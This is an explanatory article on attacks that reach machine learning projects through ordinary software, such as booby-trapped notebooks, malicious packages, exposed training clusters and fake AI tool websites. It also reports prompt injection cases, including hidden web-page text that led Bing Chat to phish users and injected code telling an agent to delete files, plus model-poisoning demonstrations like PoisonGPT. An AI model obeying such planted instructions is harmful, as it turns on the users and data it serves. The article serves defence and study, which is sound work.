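# Attacks on machine learning systems that use ordinary software: misleading websites, malicious notebooks and data theft

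## What these attacks are and which parts of a machine learning project they reach

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that a training process has adjusted to fit data. Building one also relies on ordinary software and services, including download sites, packages that other people wrote, rented computers and password-protected accounts. The machine learning pipeline is the whole chain of data, code, tools and computers through which people build, train and use a model. An attacker can enter it at most points without knowing anything about machine learning, for example by putting up a deceptive website, sharing a document that contains harmful code or publishing a malicious package. The attacker usually wants a credential (a password, key or token that grants access to an account or service), private data or the model files.

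Suppose a data scientist at a small company wants to sort customer emails by topic. She finds a tutorial that a stranger has shared as a notebook, a document that mixes text, runnable code and saved results. Jupyter is the best-known kind. She runs its cells, the separate blocks of text or code, from top to bottom, and the tutorial works. But one cell also contains a long line of scrambled characters, which she takes for a setting. The line unpacks into a few instructions that read the company's cloud key from her computer and send it to a stranger's server. By evening someone is running up a bill on the company's account, without having touched or looked at her email sorter.

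The payload is the set of instructions that did the harm. It was obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that a reader or scanner could not easily tell what it did. Sending the key out was exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system. The key left as egress, which is any network traffic leaving a computer or network, nearly all of it harmless. The stranger also used social engineering, which means deceiving a person into taking a step that helps the attacker, in this case running the notebook. The kernel, the process that executes a notebook's code, has the permissions of the account it runs under, so the payload could read anything she could without breaking in.

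### How MITRE catalogues such attacks

The stranger's preparations fall under technique AML.T0017, "Develop Capabilities", in MITRE ATLAS (2026), a public catalogue of techniques and case studies of attacks on AI systems, kept by the American non-profit MITRE. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase among the companies that supported the catalogue's recent expansion. The technique covers working out what an operation needs, building it and deploying it. The things an attacker builds are "not necessarily AI-based themselves". MITRE's examples are websites with adversarial information and Jupyter notebooks with obfuscated code for stealing data.

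MITRE also keeps a catalogue of defences called D3FEND. Its *Develop Capabilities* page repeats the definition but does not link it to any artifact, meaning a file, process or other trace that a defender could watch. This is unsurprising, because attackers do this work on their own machines and a defender usually first sees the result when someone opens the page or the notebook.

ATLAS labels each case study as either an incident, carried out by real attackers, or an exercise, demonstrated by researchers. The distinction matters because ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of general cyberattacks, is stricter and excludes behaviour that only researchers or testers have shown, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Contribute* page. The two catalogues now overlap more because ATT&CK added AI-focused techniques in October, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026).

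The labels "incident" and "exercise" don't measure harm. In July 2025 someone slipped code into Amazon's Q extension for a popular code editor, instructing an AI agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the code, but a syntax error kept it from running. MITRE ATLAS counts this as an incident. In January 2026 the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a booby-trapped add-on for the AI assistant ClawdBot, and 16 strangers downloaded and ran it within eight hours. This counts as an exercise because the add-on only warned them.

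A separate rating grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines "Feasible" as having worked in research, "Demonstrated" as having worked in a realistic test, and "Realized" as having been used by a real attacker in an incident. "Develop Capabilities" is rated Realized, but the two case studies that match MITRE's examples, a notebook on Google's Colab service and a website that misleads Microsoft's Bing Chat, are both exercises. The rating applies to the technique as a whole, so it does not prove that criminals have used either of those two tools.

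### From the downloaded data to the running service

If the data scientist's project goes ahead, it starts with a public collection of sample text. An attacker can change what the model will learn from at this stage. Many large datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content anew. In an exercise that MITRE ATLAS records, researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere found that some of the domains behind such lists had expired. For each of ten popular datasets, enough domains were for sale to carry out an attack, which could require altering as little as 0.01% of the data. The researchers bought domains and only counted the requests that arrived. Plain text and images run no code, so permissions don't matter until a program loads them. Once she copies the company's customer emails into the project, code at any later stage may be able to steal them.

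The notebook is where a stranger's code first runs with the user's permissions. Besides its visible cells, the file holds notebook metadata, which are settings the reader does not normally see. Colab runs notebooks on Google's virtual machines, which gives the user's laptop some of the protection of a sandbox, a restricted environment in which untrusted code can run without reaching anything valuable. Letting a shared notebook connect to Google Drive takes one click and can undo much of that protection, as Tony Piazza showed in the 2022 Colab exercise. The permission allows the notebook to create, edit and delete every file there and to view the user's photos and contacts. Code in the notebook could then search the Drive for saved models and open a server through which an outsider could browse the whole Drive. Google shows a warning first and advises users to read the code before agreeing.

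Her notebook then installs packages, which are bundles of code published by others and normally run under the same account as the notebook. A malicious package is a typical supply-chain attack, one that reaches victims through software, data or models they get from others. Someone uploaded a package called `torchtriton` to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, under the same name as a component of the test version of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Because the installer gave PyPI priority, it fetched the malicious package instead of the real one. According to MITRE ATLAS, the package collected data that isn't specific to machine learning: the user's name, environment variables (settings in which programs often keep keys), login keys for other machines and up to 1,000 files from the home directory. It sent them out inside encrypted DNS queries, the lookups a computer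 uses to find a website's address.

She rents a training computer for the heavy work. Code there runs with the permissions of the training job's account, which may have access to far more than her laptop does. The best-documented incident involves Ray, a tool for spreading AI work over many machines. Ray accepts jobs without requiring a login, and its default settings may leave it open to the internet. Researchers at the security firm Oligo found that attackers had been exploiting exposed Ray clusters for at least seven months. The attackers could access cloud keys, OpenAI and Hugging Face tokens and payment credentials, and they used some clusters to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo valued the compromised machines at nearly a billion dollars, a figure that reflects the price of the hardware, not the losses. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, disputes that the missing login is a flaw, because it designed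 Ray for use inside a protected network.

An attacker may not need to contact the training computer. *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins's study from IBM's team of hired attackers, points out that training computers commonly fetch the latest code from a shared repository and run it automatically. Anyone who can edit the repository can therefore run code with the training computer's permissions.

The finished model goes into a model store, often a registry that tracks versions and marks the ones ready for use. An attacker who copies a model can build a rival product from it, look for inputs that fool it, or search it for embedded passwords. An attacker may also replace the model. Researchers at Trend Micro found over 8,000 private container registries (stores of packaged software) open to the internet, containing 1,453 distinct models. About 70% of the registries allowed outsiders to write as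 well as read. Some model file formats can also carry code, which runs with the permissions of whoever loads the file.

Attackers can often use credentials found at one stage to get into the next. In one of Hawkins's scenarios, an attacker uses a phishing email to get into a data scientist's workstation, finds a login there for the company's notebooks, finds the model registry's password in plain text in a notebook, and downloads the models. Hawkins's team has carried out such scenarios against clients who hired it to attack them, which shows that these attacks can work in real companies, but not how often criminals use them.

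The last part is the deployed service, the email sorter answering requests under its own account. An attacker who takes over that account can read what customers send in, change the replies or spend the company's money. MITRE ATLAS describes attackers who used a known flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, to enter victims' systems, where they found unprotected cloud keys. They tested which language models the keys unlocked and set up a relay that could be used to resell the access, which could cost the victims thousands of dollars a day. Attackers can also extract a model that is shipped inside an app. The firm Skyld recovered models from Google Photos on Android, some of them stored without encryption.

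### Attacks on the model and attacks around it

Academic work on the security of machine learning has mostly concerned something else. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, define their field as the study of attacks that "exploit the statistical, data-based nature" of these systems. The classic attack uses an adversarial example, an input altered so that a model gives a wrong answer, such as a stop sign that a car's vision system reads as a speed limit. The attacker typically finds the alteration by calculation. If $x$ is the image, $y$ its true label, $f$ the model and $L$ a measure of how wrong the model is, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$, no larger than some small limit $\varepsilon$, that makes the error as big as possible:

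$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y)$$

Optimised poisoning applies the same idea to training. The attacker calculates which examples to plant in the data so that a model trained on them will make a chosen mistake.

A rough way to tell the two kinds of attack apart is to imagine replacing the model with a spreadsheet. The theft of the cloud key would still have worked, since the notebook could have been about any subject, but the altered stop sign would have had no effect. The two attacks therefore need different defences. Training a model to resist altered inputs doesn't protect a key stored in an environment variable, and locking away the key doesn't keep the model from misreading the sign.

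The test works better on single steps than on whole attacks. Vassilev and colleagues note that the impact of an attack on a model may also depend on weaknesses in the infrastructure around the model. Prompt injection, text placed where a language model will read it and meant to be followed as an instruction, is a borderline case. In a 2023 exercise, Kai Greshake of Saarland University put instructions on a web page in letters of size zero, invisible to a person. Bing Chat, which could read the page a user had open, then tried to get the user to reveal their name and click a link that sent it to the attacker. The attack required only a web page and a few sentences, with no calculation, so MITRE files the website under "Develop Capabilities". The same text would have no effect on a spreadsheet, however, so NIST's taxonomy includes prompt injection among attacks on models. The two classifications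 are compatible because MITRE's concerns the tool that the attacker builds, while NIST's concerns the weakness that the tool exploits.

*PoisonGPT*, a July 2023 demonstration by Huynh and Hardouin, combines both kinds of attack more plainly. They used a published editing method to change the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, under the account name "EleuterAI", which omits the "h" in the real name. The edit attacks the model's mathematics, while the lookalike page is ordinary impersonation and could just as easily have delivered password-stealing malware.

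The edited model and the misleading account name call for different checks, and in this case checking the name was easier and more effective. Huynh and Hardouin found that the edited model's accuracy on a standard benchmark, ToxiGen, differed from the original's by only 0.1%, and concluded that such tests can hardly detect the edit. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because ToxiGen concerns toxic language and is unlikely to reveal a false fact about the moon. Huynh and Hardouin's company was also about to launch a tool for proving where a model comes from. Still, a narrow edit will get past any test that doesn't happen to cover it, whereas reading the account name carefully would have stopped this attack, as they concede. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's own administrators upload to the genuine account, and it disabled the false one after the disclosure.

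An attacker can also use a lookalike page without altering a model's weights. Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI* reports that the security firm HiddenLayer found a repository posing as an OpenAI release, with the harmful code in files beside the model. Even a thorough examination of the weights would not have revealed this code.

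## Why attackers often choose ordinary software over attacks on the model

An attacker who wants a company's cloud key has little reason to study the company's model. The usual explanation is that conventional methods require less knowledge of the target, work on many victims at once, reuse existing tools, and yield things the attacker can sell or use again. These claims hold fairly well for theft, but less well when the attacker wants a model to give a wrong answer. In some of those cases, attacking the model is the easiest option.

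### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. An attacker spends a week preparing a notebook with a hidden payload and sends it to 500 people, each of whom has an independent 1% chance of running it. The chance that all 500 leave it alone is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, so the chance of catching at least one person is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

In a hypothetical example, one attacker spends a week writing a malicious notebook that five people, on average, will run. A second attacker spends six weeks working out an input that fools one bank's fraud model, with a 50% chance of success. The first attacker can expect five successes per week of work, while the second can expect one every twelve weeks. The bank may also retrain its model, in which case the second attacker may have to start again.

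The 99.3% figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If each person has only a 0.1% chance of running the notebook, the chance that at least one of them does drops to 39%. The figure also assumes that each person's outcome is independent of the others. Suppose instead that all 500 people use the same email service, and its filter has a 50% chance of blocking every copy and otherwise blocks none. The attacker then succeeds just under half the time, and adding more recipients on that service can't raise the chance above 50%.

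The attacker also has to be indifferent about who the victims are. If only five of the 500 people work at the company the attacker wants, the chance of catching at least one of those five is 4.9%. A thief looking for cloud keys can usually accept those odds, because one company's computing time is about as useful as another's, but a fraudster who needs a particular bank to approve a particular payment can't.

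A stolen password helps the fraudster only if it opens a system that makes or records the bank's decisions. Getting that access, where possible, is often easier than fooling the model. The 2025 paper *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, gives the example of someone who wants to change a patient's cancer diagnosis. Researchers have shown how to alter a scan so that a model misreads it, but an attacker who can reach the scan undetected could more easily edit the patient's record. An attacker without such access can't get the same result by sending a lure to 500 strangers, and has to fool the model from outside.

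### What attackers can reuse and sell

Even when attackers have to get past a model, existing tools often let them do so without attacking the model itself. For example, antivirus products use machine learning to recognise malicious files, but Raff and colleagues point out that malware writers can hide a file's contents with widely available "packing" software, without having to calculate anything.

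However, attacks on models can be reusable too. Researchers at the firm Skylight found a single string of text that made the antivirus product Cylance accept malicious files when it was added to the end of them, according to MITRE. Finding the string took skill, but anyone who had it could then have tried it against every Cylance customer. Criminals already sell at least one reusable tool, ProKYC, which the security firm Cato Networks found on sale. It makes fake identity documents and deepfake selfie videos to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. The buyer needs no knowledge of machine learning, so attacking a model may be difficult only for whoever does it first.

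Stolen credentials are easy to turn into money, for example by reselling access to the language models they unlock. A wrong prediction is usually valuable only to someone who has arranged to profit from it. Identity checks are an exception, because a wrong answer can release money directly. Between October 2020 and December 2021, one man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California. He put photos of himself in wigs on fake driving licences, then wore the matching wig for the selfie that the identity service ID.me compared with the licence. He received at least $3.4 million and was later sentenced to six years and nine months in prison. In China, two people got past a tax office's facial recognition by hijacking the camera feed, and collected $77 million through false invoices. According to Raff and colleagues, the pair used deepfakes made from stolen photos.

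### Simple tricks against a phishing detector

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known evidence on how attackers treat models. It reports that a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, found no real incident that stemmed from an adversarial example. The gradients in the title are calculations that show which small changes to an input will raise a model's error fastest. Most academic attacks rely on them, and computing them directly requires access to the model's internals.

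Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company that runs a phishing detector, which looks for web pages that imitate a trusted brand in order to collect passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, and experts had to sort them by hand. The researchers found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. They looked more closely at a small part of the rest, and the project page for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The attackers had used decades-old tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching the logos.

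According to MITRE, which lists this as incident CS0032, the altered logos defeated the image classifier that compares a page's appearance with known brands. But the detector combined several classifiers, including one that looks for input forms, and the other components still flagged the pages.

This evidence is incomplete because the researchers examined only pages that the detector was unsure about. A skilled attacker who optimised a page against the detector would aim for a confident verdict of "safe", and a page that got one would never have reached the experts. The study therefore shows that simple tricks are common, but it doesn't rule out calculated ones. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this, answering "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

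The other two case studies are about the work it takes to beat a whole system. Facebook filters spam through several layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many test messages to see what gets through. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few messages reach. The verdict is also delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell which change made the difference.

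The remaining case study is a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries (test submissions) as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their own knowledge of phishing. Researchers normally judge an attack's efficiency by its number of queries, but a criminal who pays for people's time might prefer the third-place team's attack because it was ready sooner.

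Apruzzese and colleagues also surveyed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. They classed 88 as adversarial machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Just three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour. Research from those years therefore provides very little evidence of what an attack on a model would cost a criminal, which is the most important figure for the cost argument.

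### What an outsider can reach

Attacks on a model require more knowledge partly because companies give outsiders little access. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports an anonymous survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. The survey, conducted between April and July 2023, asked which parts of a system an outsider could see or change. The paper compares the answers with the assumptions behind six well-studied kinds of attack: poisoning, backdoors, evasion (the use of adversarial examples), copying a model, and two ways of inferring facts about the training data.

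Only 7.7% of respondents said that the model was publicly available, and 4.1% described a system open to the strongest form of evasion, in which the attacker can see the model's internals and choose its inputs. The share rises to 34.6% for attackers who can't see the internals, but they usually have to learn about the model by sending it queries. Grosse and colleagues compared the number of queries that companies allow with the number that 11 published evasion methods need.

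| Queries an outsider can send | Share of respondents | Published methods that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Few companies set their query limit at the number most of the methods need, but a method that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows more. About 24% of respondents, the total for the last three groups that gave an answer, had systems within reach of such a method. Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six kinds of attack are possible against some real systems, but that researchers often assume the attacker can do more than is realistic. In poisoning research, for example, 13 of 16 papers assumed that the attacker could change 10% to 30% of the training data. Among respondents,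 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data, although some of these companies took much of their data from public sources that an attacker might alter.

The survey also shows that the same companies are much easier to reach through software. Of the respondents, 88.8% used open-source code in their work and 48.1% adapted models made by others. An attacker can distribute a malicious package or model file through those channels without knowing anything about the company's own model. The figures show how many respondents were exposed to such attacks, but not how many were attacked.

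The answers are self-reported and come mostly from Europe and North America. Grosse and colleagues excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and prompt injection isn't among the six attacks. The results may therefore have little bearing on chatbots and AI agents, which often take in text from strangers.

### Later support and objections

Several later works reach the same conclusion as Apruzzese and colleagues, but some mainly cite that study and so add little independent evidence. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) says a decade of research on adversarial robustness has yet to show much practical effect, but warns that the risk could change as vision models gain direct control over physical systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using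 gradients, and adds reasons specific to systems that watch network traffic for break-ins. Outsiders can't normally query these systems, and the measurements they use depend on one another, so an attacker can't freely change just one of them.

Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on the company's own tests. It concludes that breaking an AI system doesn't require computing gradients, and it recommends trying simple techniques first and combining weaknesses across the whole system. The tests are good evidence about what works, though criminals may choose different methods from Microsoft's testers.

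Raff and colleagues make the most developed argument that attacking a model takes more effort than other methods. In experiments, attackers with full knowledge of a model can succeed 100% of the time, but with realistic, partial knowledge the rate falls to 33% or lower. Full knowledge generally requires an earlier break-in, and by then the attacker probably has easier options. Raff and colleagues also examined eight attacks described as real-world, most of them from MITRE's catalogue. Only two had taken place outside research or responsible disclosure: the Chinese tax fraud and Microsoft's alleged copying of Google's search results, an accusation Google made in 2011 and Microsoft denied.

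They also worked out when a company should pay for a model that resists adversarial examples, given that such models usually make more ordinary mistakes. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the normal model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy that the resistant model gives up. If every mistake costs the same, and training costs nothing extra, the two models are equally good when

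$$z = pA$$

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the resistant model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, which leaves it at 94.05%. This assumes that a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary mistake. If it does 100 times as much, the resistant model can lose almost 48 points. Raff and colleagues therefore exempt banks, governments and companies that supply models to others from their advice. They also expect that if companies improve only their conventional security, attacking the model will eventually take the least effort.

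*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) raises a different objection, which is that attackers can automate their search for a working attack without computing gradients. They can make random changes to a malicious file, keep whichever version does best against the detector, and repeat, though this is slower than using gradients. The finding that real attackers don't compute gradients therefore doesn't mean they will keep editing logos by hand. How well such a search works depends largely on how many queries the detector allows.

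### Counting the cases in MITRE's catalogue

MITRE ATLAS allows a rough check because it lists both attacks by criminals and demonstrations by researchers. The July 2026 release contains 68 case studies, of which 18 are incidents and 50 are exercises. The catalogue doesn't sort them by whether the attack needed machine learning, so this report counts a case as needing it if the attackers had to train a model, alter a model's weights or structure, or run an automated search for inputs that would fool a model. Writing a prompt, editing an image by hand or using a finished AI tool doesn't count. Sorting MITRE's summaries this way gives the following result.

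| | Incidents | Exercises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed machine learning | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Did not need it | 17 | 40 | 57 |
| Total | 18 | 50 | 68 |

Four of the classifications are debatable. Three cases involve deepfakes, which the rule treats as finished tools even though somebody had to train them. In the fourth, researchers got past a detector of infected computers by altering domain names with a general-purpose method. Counting all four as machine learning would raise the total from 11 to 15, and the incidents from one to three. It is also odd that MITRE labels the exposure of source code from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, as an incident, since security researchers were the ones who got in.

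Eight of the 17 incidents that needed no machine learning were attacks on ordinary software, in which the attackers never had to mislead a model. These include the malicious PyTorch package, the hijacked Ray clusters, and a fake add-on for the email service Postmark that secretly copied every message to the attacker. In the other nine, the attackers did try to mislead a model or make it do something harmful, but they used simple methods, such as wearing wigs, sending abusive tweets to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, or hiding instructions in malware for AI scanners to report that they had found nothing. (The hidden instructions didn't work on the models that researchers tried.) The catalogue is therefore better evidence that attackers prefer simple methods than that they avoid attacking models.

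All ten exercises that needed machine learning had entered the catalogue by the end of October 2023. Of the 39 cases numbered CS0029 and above, 11 are incidents and only one needed machine learning. Researchers have turned mostly to prompt injection, which needs no calculation, so attacking the model no longer has to take many resources if the system reads text from strangers.

None of these figures is a rate. MITRE collects attacks on AI systems, so an ordinary password theft at an AI company may never appear in its collection, which would make conventional attacks look rarer than they are. The exercises reflect what researchers find interesting. The incidents include only those that somebody noticed and reported, and a security firm with products to sell often did the reporting.

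Attacks on models may also be harder to notice. A stolen cloud key tends to lead to an unexpected bill, whereas a fooled model gives a wrong answer, which can look like an ordinary error. Grosse and colleagues asked how detectable attacks are, but the replies clustered around the middle of a 100-point scale and were too uninformative to use. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) states that attacks on machine learning systems are significantly more frequent than many practitioners realise, but this doesn't show whether practitioners are missing attacks on models or attacks that use ordinary software.

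### When the model is what the attacker wants

The one incident that clearly needed machine learning is also the largest piece of evidence against the cost argument. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had been copying the abilities of its model Claude. According to MITRE's summary (case CS0056), the companies sent about 16 million queries from about 24,000 accounts, then trained their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation.

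Raff and colleagues had argued that it was unrealistic for most companies to worry about model theft, because a thief could more easily build a model from scratch and a stolen copy is never better than the original. Their example was a study in which researchers copied a translation service for one pair of languages. Copying the whole service, with its more than 100 languages, would have meant running the attack over 5,000 times. This reasoning fails in the Claude case because a copy that is worse than the original may still be better than anything the copier could build alone. The three companies also had the staff and computers to train large models, so they had already spent much of the money that attacking a model usually requires.

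The campaign also relied on the conventional step of acquiring thousands of accounts. It spread sixteen million queries over 24,000 accounts, or about 670 each. Some accounts were no doubt much busier than others, but at that average a limit on each account might do little, and a defender would have to recognise that the accounts belong together.

### How AI assistance changes the costs

AI tools can do some of the work in a conventional attack. In July 2025 Ukrainian authorities reported LAMEHUG, malware linked to the Russian state-backed group APT28. According to MITRE, it arrived by ordinary phishing email and then used a language model to write the commands it ran on the victim's computer. In an exercise two months earlier, a researcher used ChatGPT to build a deceptive website. Neither case shows how much time or money the AI saved.

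Lures that take less effort to produce may matter most for targeted attacks. In the invented example, trying the notebook once on each of five employees had a 4.9% chance of success. If an AI agent can write 20 different lures for each employee, and each lure has an independent 1% chance of working, the total rises to 63%. This is an upper estimate, because real people would probably grow suspicious long before the twentieth message. Still, it suggests that automation can make sending many lures worthwhile against one chosen company, when it used to make sense only against a large group.

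The same tools could also shorten the six weeks of skilled work needed to attack the bank's fraud model, which would narrow the gap in effort between that attack and one that uses ordinary software.

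## Checking a website that offers an AI tool, model or code

Many attackers who copy the web page of a popular AI tool buy search advertisements to bring people to the copy. A sponsored result appears above the ordinary ones just when someone is looking for the tool, and there is no email for a company's filter to block. Push Security reported in *InstallFix*, an investigation from March 2026, that search engines lead visitors to four in five of the ClickFix pages it intercepts, which are pages that persuade visitors to run a harmful command. Push Security sells protection for web browsers, and a firm that monitors email would probably see a different mix.

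Other visitors arrive from social media, a forum comment, or a supposed recruiter who sends a "coding test" to download and run. The attacker often picks a web address that resembles the real one. Jungco (2026) reports in *186 Fake AI Domains Tied to ClickFix, Search Hijacks* that the security firm Island found 186 domains (registered website names) imitating AI products. Some led to ClickFix pages, others to software that takes over the browser or redirects its searches.

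The attack then depends on what the visitor does, which is often downloading a file or pasting a command. *Fake AI Attacks Target US Firms* (Sultan, 2026) describes how fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads and setup guides steal company passwords and browser sessions, based on 1,258 submissions analysed by ANY.RUN, a service for examining suspicious files. A thief with a stolen session can use the logged-in account without the password.

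Some pages show a false login form instead. Fadilpašić (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude imitated in fake ads that steal credentials*, describes advertisements that led people to give up both their passwords and the one-time codes meant to protect an account if its password leaks. The attackers wanted advertisers' accounts, which, Push Security points out, let criminals buy more malicious advertisements with someone else's money. A visitor may also grant a browser extension too much access. SC Media's *New ChocoPoC trojan targets security researchers with fake exploit code* (2026) describes an extension named "Google Notes" that requested access to every website, the browsing history and the clipboard, which is far more than taking notes requires.

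### Fake video generators on Facebook

*Text-to-Malware* (Ion, Joven and Gupta, 2025) describes one of the largest documented campaigns, run by a group that Google's security firm Mandiant tracks as UNC6032 and links to Vietnam. From at least mid-2024, the group ran more than 30 websites posing as AI video generators such as Luma AI and Kling AI. It promoted them with thousands of advertisements, nearly all on Facebook, and posted some from hijacked accounts.

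On the fake Luma AI site, a visitor typed a description of a video, watched a loading bar and then saw a download button. The download was one of the attackers' ready-made archives, whatever the visitor had typed. The file inside had a video icon, and its name contained ".mp4", then at least 13 blank characters, then ".exe". The blank characters pushed ".exe", the ending that marks a Windows program, out of view.

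Opening it produced an error message meant to trick the visitor into trying again, because the first run only unpacked the malware and the second run started it. The malware installed two backdoors, which give an attacker remote control of a computer, and a tool for downloading more malware. One backdoor could record keystrokes, and the other looked for 48 browser extensions, including password managers and cryptocurrency wallets.

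Mandiant responded to one infection that began with a Facebook ad, and found related sites by searching Meta's and LinkedIn's public ad libraries. For a sample of just over 120 ads, Meta's library gave a total reach of more than 2.3 million users in the EU. Five of those ads, none of which ran for longer than six days, account for almost half of that total. Reach is an estimate of how many accounts saw an ad at least once, so it doesn't show how many people downloaded the file. The total may also count a person more than once if they saw several of the ads.

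Meta removed a large share of the campaign in 2024, before Mandiant reported more of it to the company. But the group kept registering new domains and usually advertised each one within a few days, sometimes on the same day. A list of known malicious sites will always lag somewhat behind such an attacker.

### ClickFix and fake installation pages

Microsoft (2025) first saw ClickFix in email campaigns between March and June 2024. A typical ClickFix page shows a box labelled "Verify you are human". When the visitor clicks it, the page silently copies a command to the clipboard, then displays instructions to open the Windows Run box, paste and press Enter. Many commands include a phrase such as "I am not a robot" and a made-up verification number, presumably so the pasted text looks like part of the test. The Center for Internet Security's *ClickFix* (2025) explains that the technique exploits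 people's familiarity with such tests.

ClickFix gets past download warnings because the browser never downloads the program. Normally, when someone downloads a Mac application, the browser marks the file as coming from the internet, which prompts macOS to check who signed the program and whether Apple has scanned it before letting it open. With ClickFix, the visitor enters a command in Terminal, a trusted program, that fetches the attacker's code directly, which can avoid these checks (Microsoft, 2026). On Windows, the code often runs only in memory, inside Windows' own programs, so a scanner may find no suspicious program file.

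Some systems now warn users about what they paste into a terminal. Windows Terminal warns about pasting several lines at once, which Microsoft suggests is why attackers moved to the Run box. Since version 26.4, macOS has shown a warning when someone pastes a potentially malicious command into Terminal, but only if it detects that the command is suspicious.

Many real developer tools are installed by pasting a command from a website, so the InstallFix pages that Push Security found don't have to give visitors a reason to paste one, as a fake test does. The attackers copied the installation page of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and changed little except the commands. The page's other links led to the real site, so a victim could carry on without noticing anything wrong. Push Security identified the malware as Amatera, which steals saved passwords and browser sessions. Its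 makers rent it out to criminals. Bitdefender's *Windows and macOS Malware Spreads via Fake “Claude Code” Google Ads* documents the same campaign.

Many of the fake addresses were not very convincing. Push Security lists 18 addresses for the cloned pages, and 15 of them were on Cloudflare Pages, Squarespace or Tencent EdgeOne. These services let customers publish a page under the provider's domain. Five of the 18 addresses were meaningless strings of letters. The attackers evidently expected many visitors not to read the address.

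Trend Micro's *InstallFix and Claude Code* found targets in Malaysia, the Netherlands, Thailand and the United States, including in government and education. An employee of one customer assumed the page was legitimate because Google carried the advertisement. Trend Micro's introduction calls the malware state-linked, but its analysis ties the technical traces only to RedLine, a well-known criminal password stealer. Push Security noted that different fake pages delivered different malware, which may explain why the two firms name different programs.

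A malicious website can look harmless to a scanner or to a colleague who opens the same link on another computer, so neither check proves that it is safe. Microsoft tracked more than 250 ClickFix domains aimed at Mac users, many with names made from the word "file" and two random words. At first the sites showed the malicious command to every visitor. Later they examined each visitor's browser, screen and graphics chip, and showed the command mainly to people who seemed to be using a real Mac, on a page with a forged "Verified Publisher" badge. A visitor with a Windows browser might see a page for a freight company, and a simple scanner might receive an empty page.

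### ChocoPoC

Code offered on a page can also work as promised and still harm whoever runs it. When a serious security flaw becomes public, researchers share proofs of concept, short programs that demonstrate it. El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya note in *SecurePoC* that nothing guarantees that these come from trustworthy people. In the ChocoPoC campaign, an attacker published at least seven booby-trapped proofs of concept on the code-sharing site GitHub between November 2025 and June 2026, timed to follow widely reported flaws.

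YesWeHack's *Don’t eat the ChocoPoCs!* (2026), written with the security firm Sekoia, traces the harm to a package called `skytext`. The repository listed another package, `frint`, among its requirements, and `frint` required `skytext`. `skytext` was advertised as a way to colour terminal text, and it contained a compiled file that a person can't simply read. The demonstration worked, according to UT Austin RSOC's *The exploit was real. The trap was hiding in its dependencies* (2026). But the malware could steal browser passwords, copy files and run any command the attacker sent.

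VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products, reported no detections for the malware. The compiled file also stopped unless Python had loaded the demonstration script, so a sandbox that opened only the package would have detected nothing. Once active, the malware planted files that run whenever Python starts, so deleting the repository doesn't remove it.

YesWeHack found the malware through manual review. On 25 June 2026, a GitHub user suggested two proofs of concept to its team, which checked the code, the authors and every required package before running anything. The owner of one repository had opened the account two weeks earlier, the package `frint` was a month old, and the package `skytext` was also new. The team then searched an archive of similar repositories for the same packages and found more repositories that used them. It believes the user who suggested the proofs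 of concept didn't know about the malware.

About 2,400 downloads of `skytext` suggest that some researchers installed it, but YesWeHack says the downloads don't prove any infections. The targets were security testers, not machine learning practitioners, but someone trying out a new model does much the same thing when they copy a stranger's repository, install the listed packages and run the example.

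### Five checks and what each one misses

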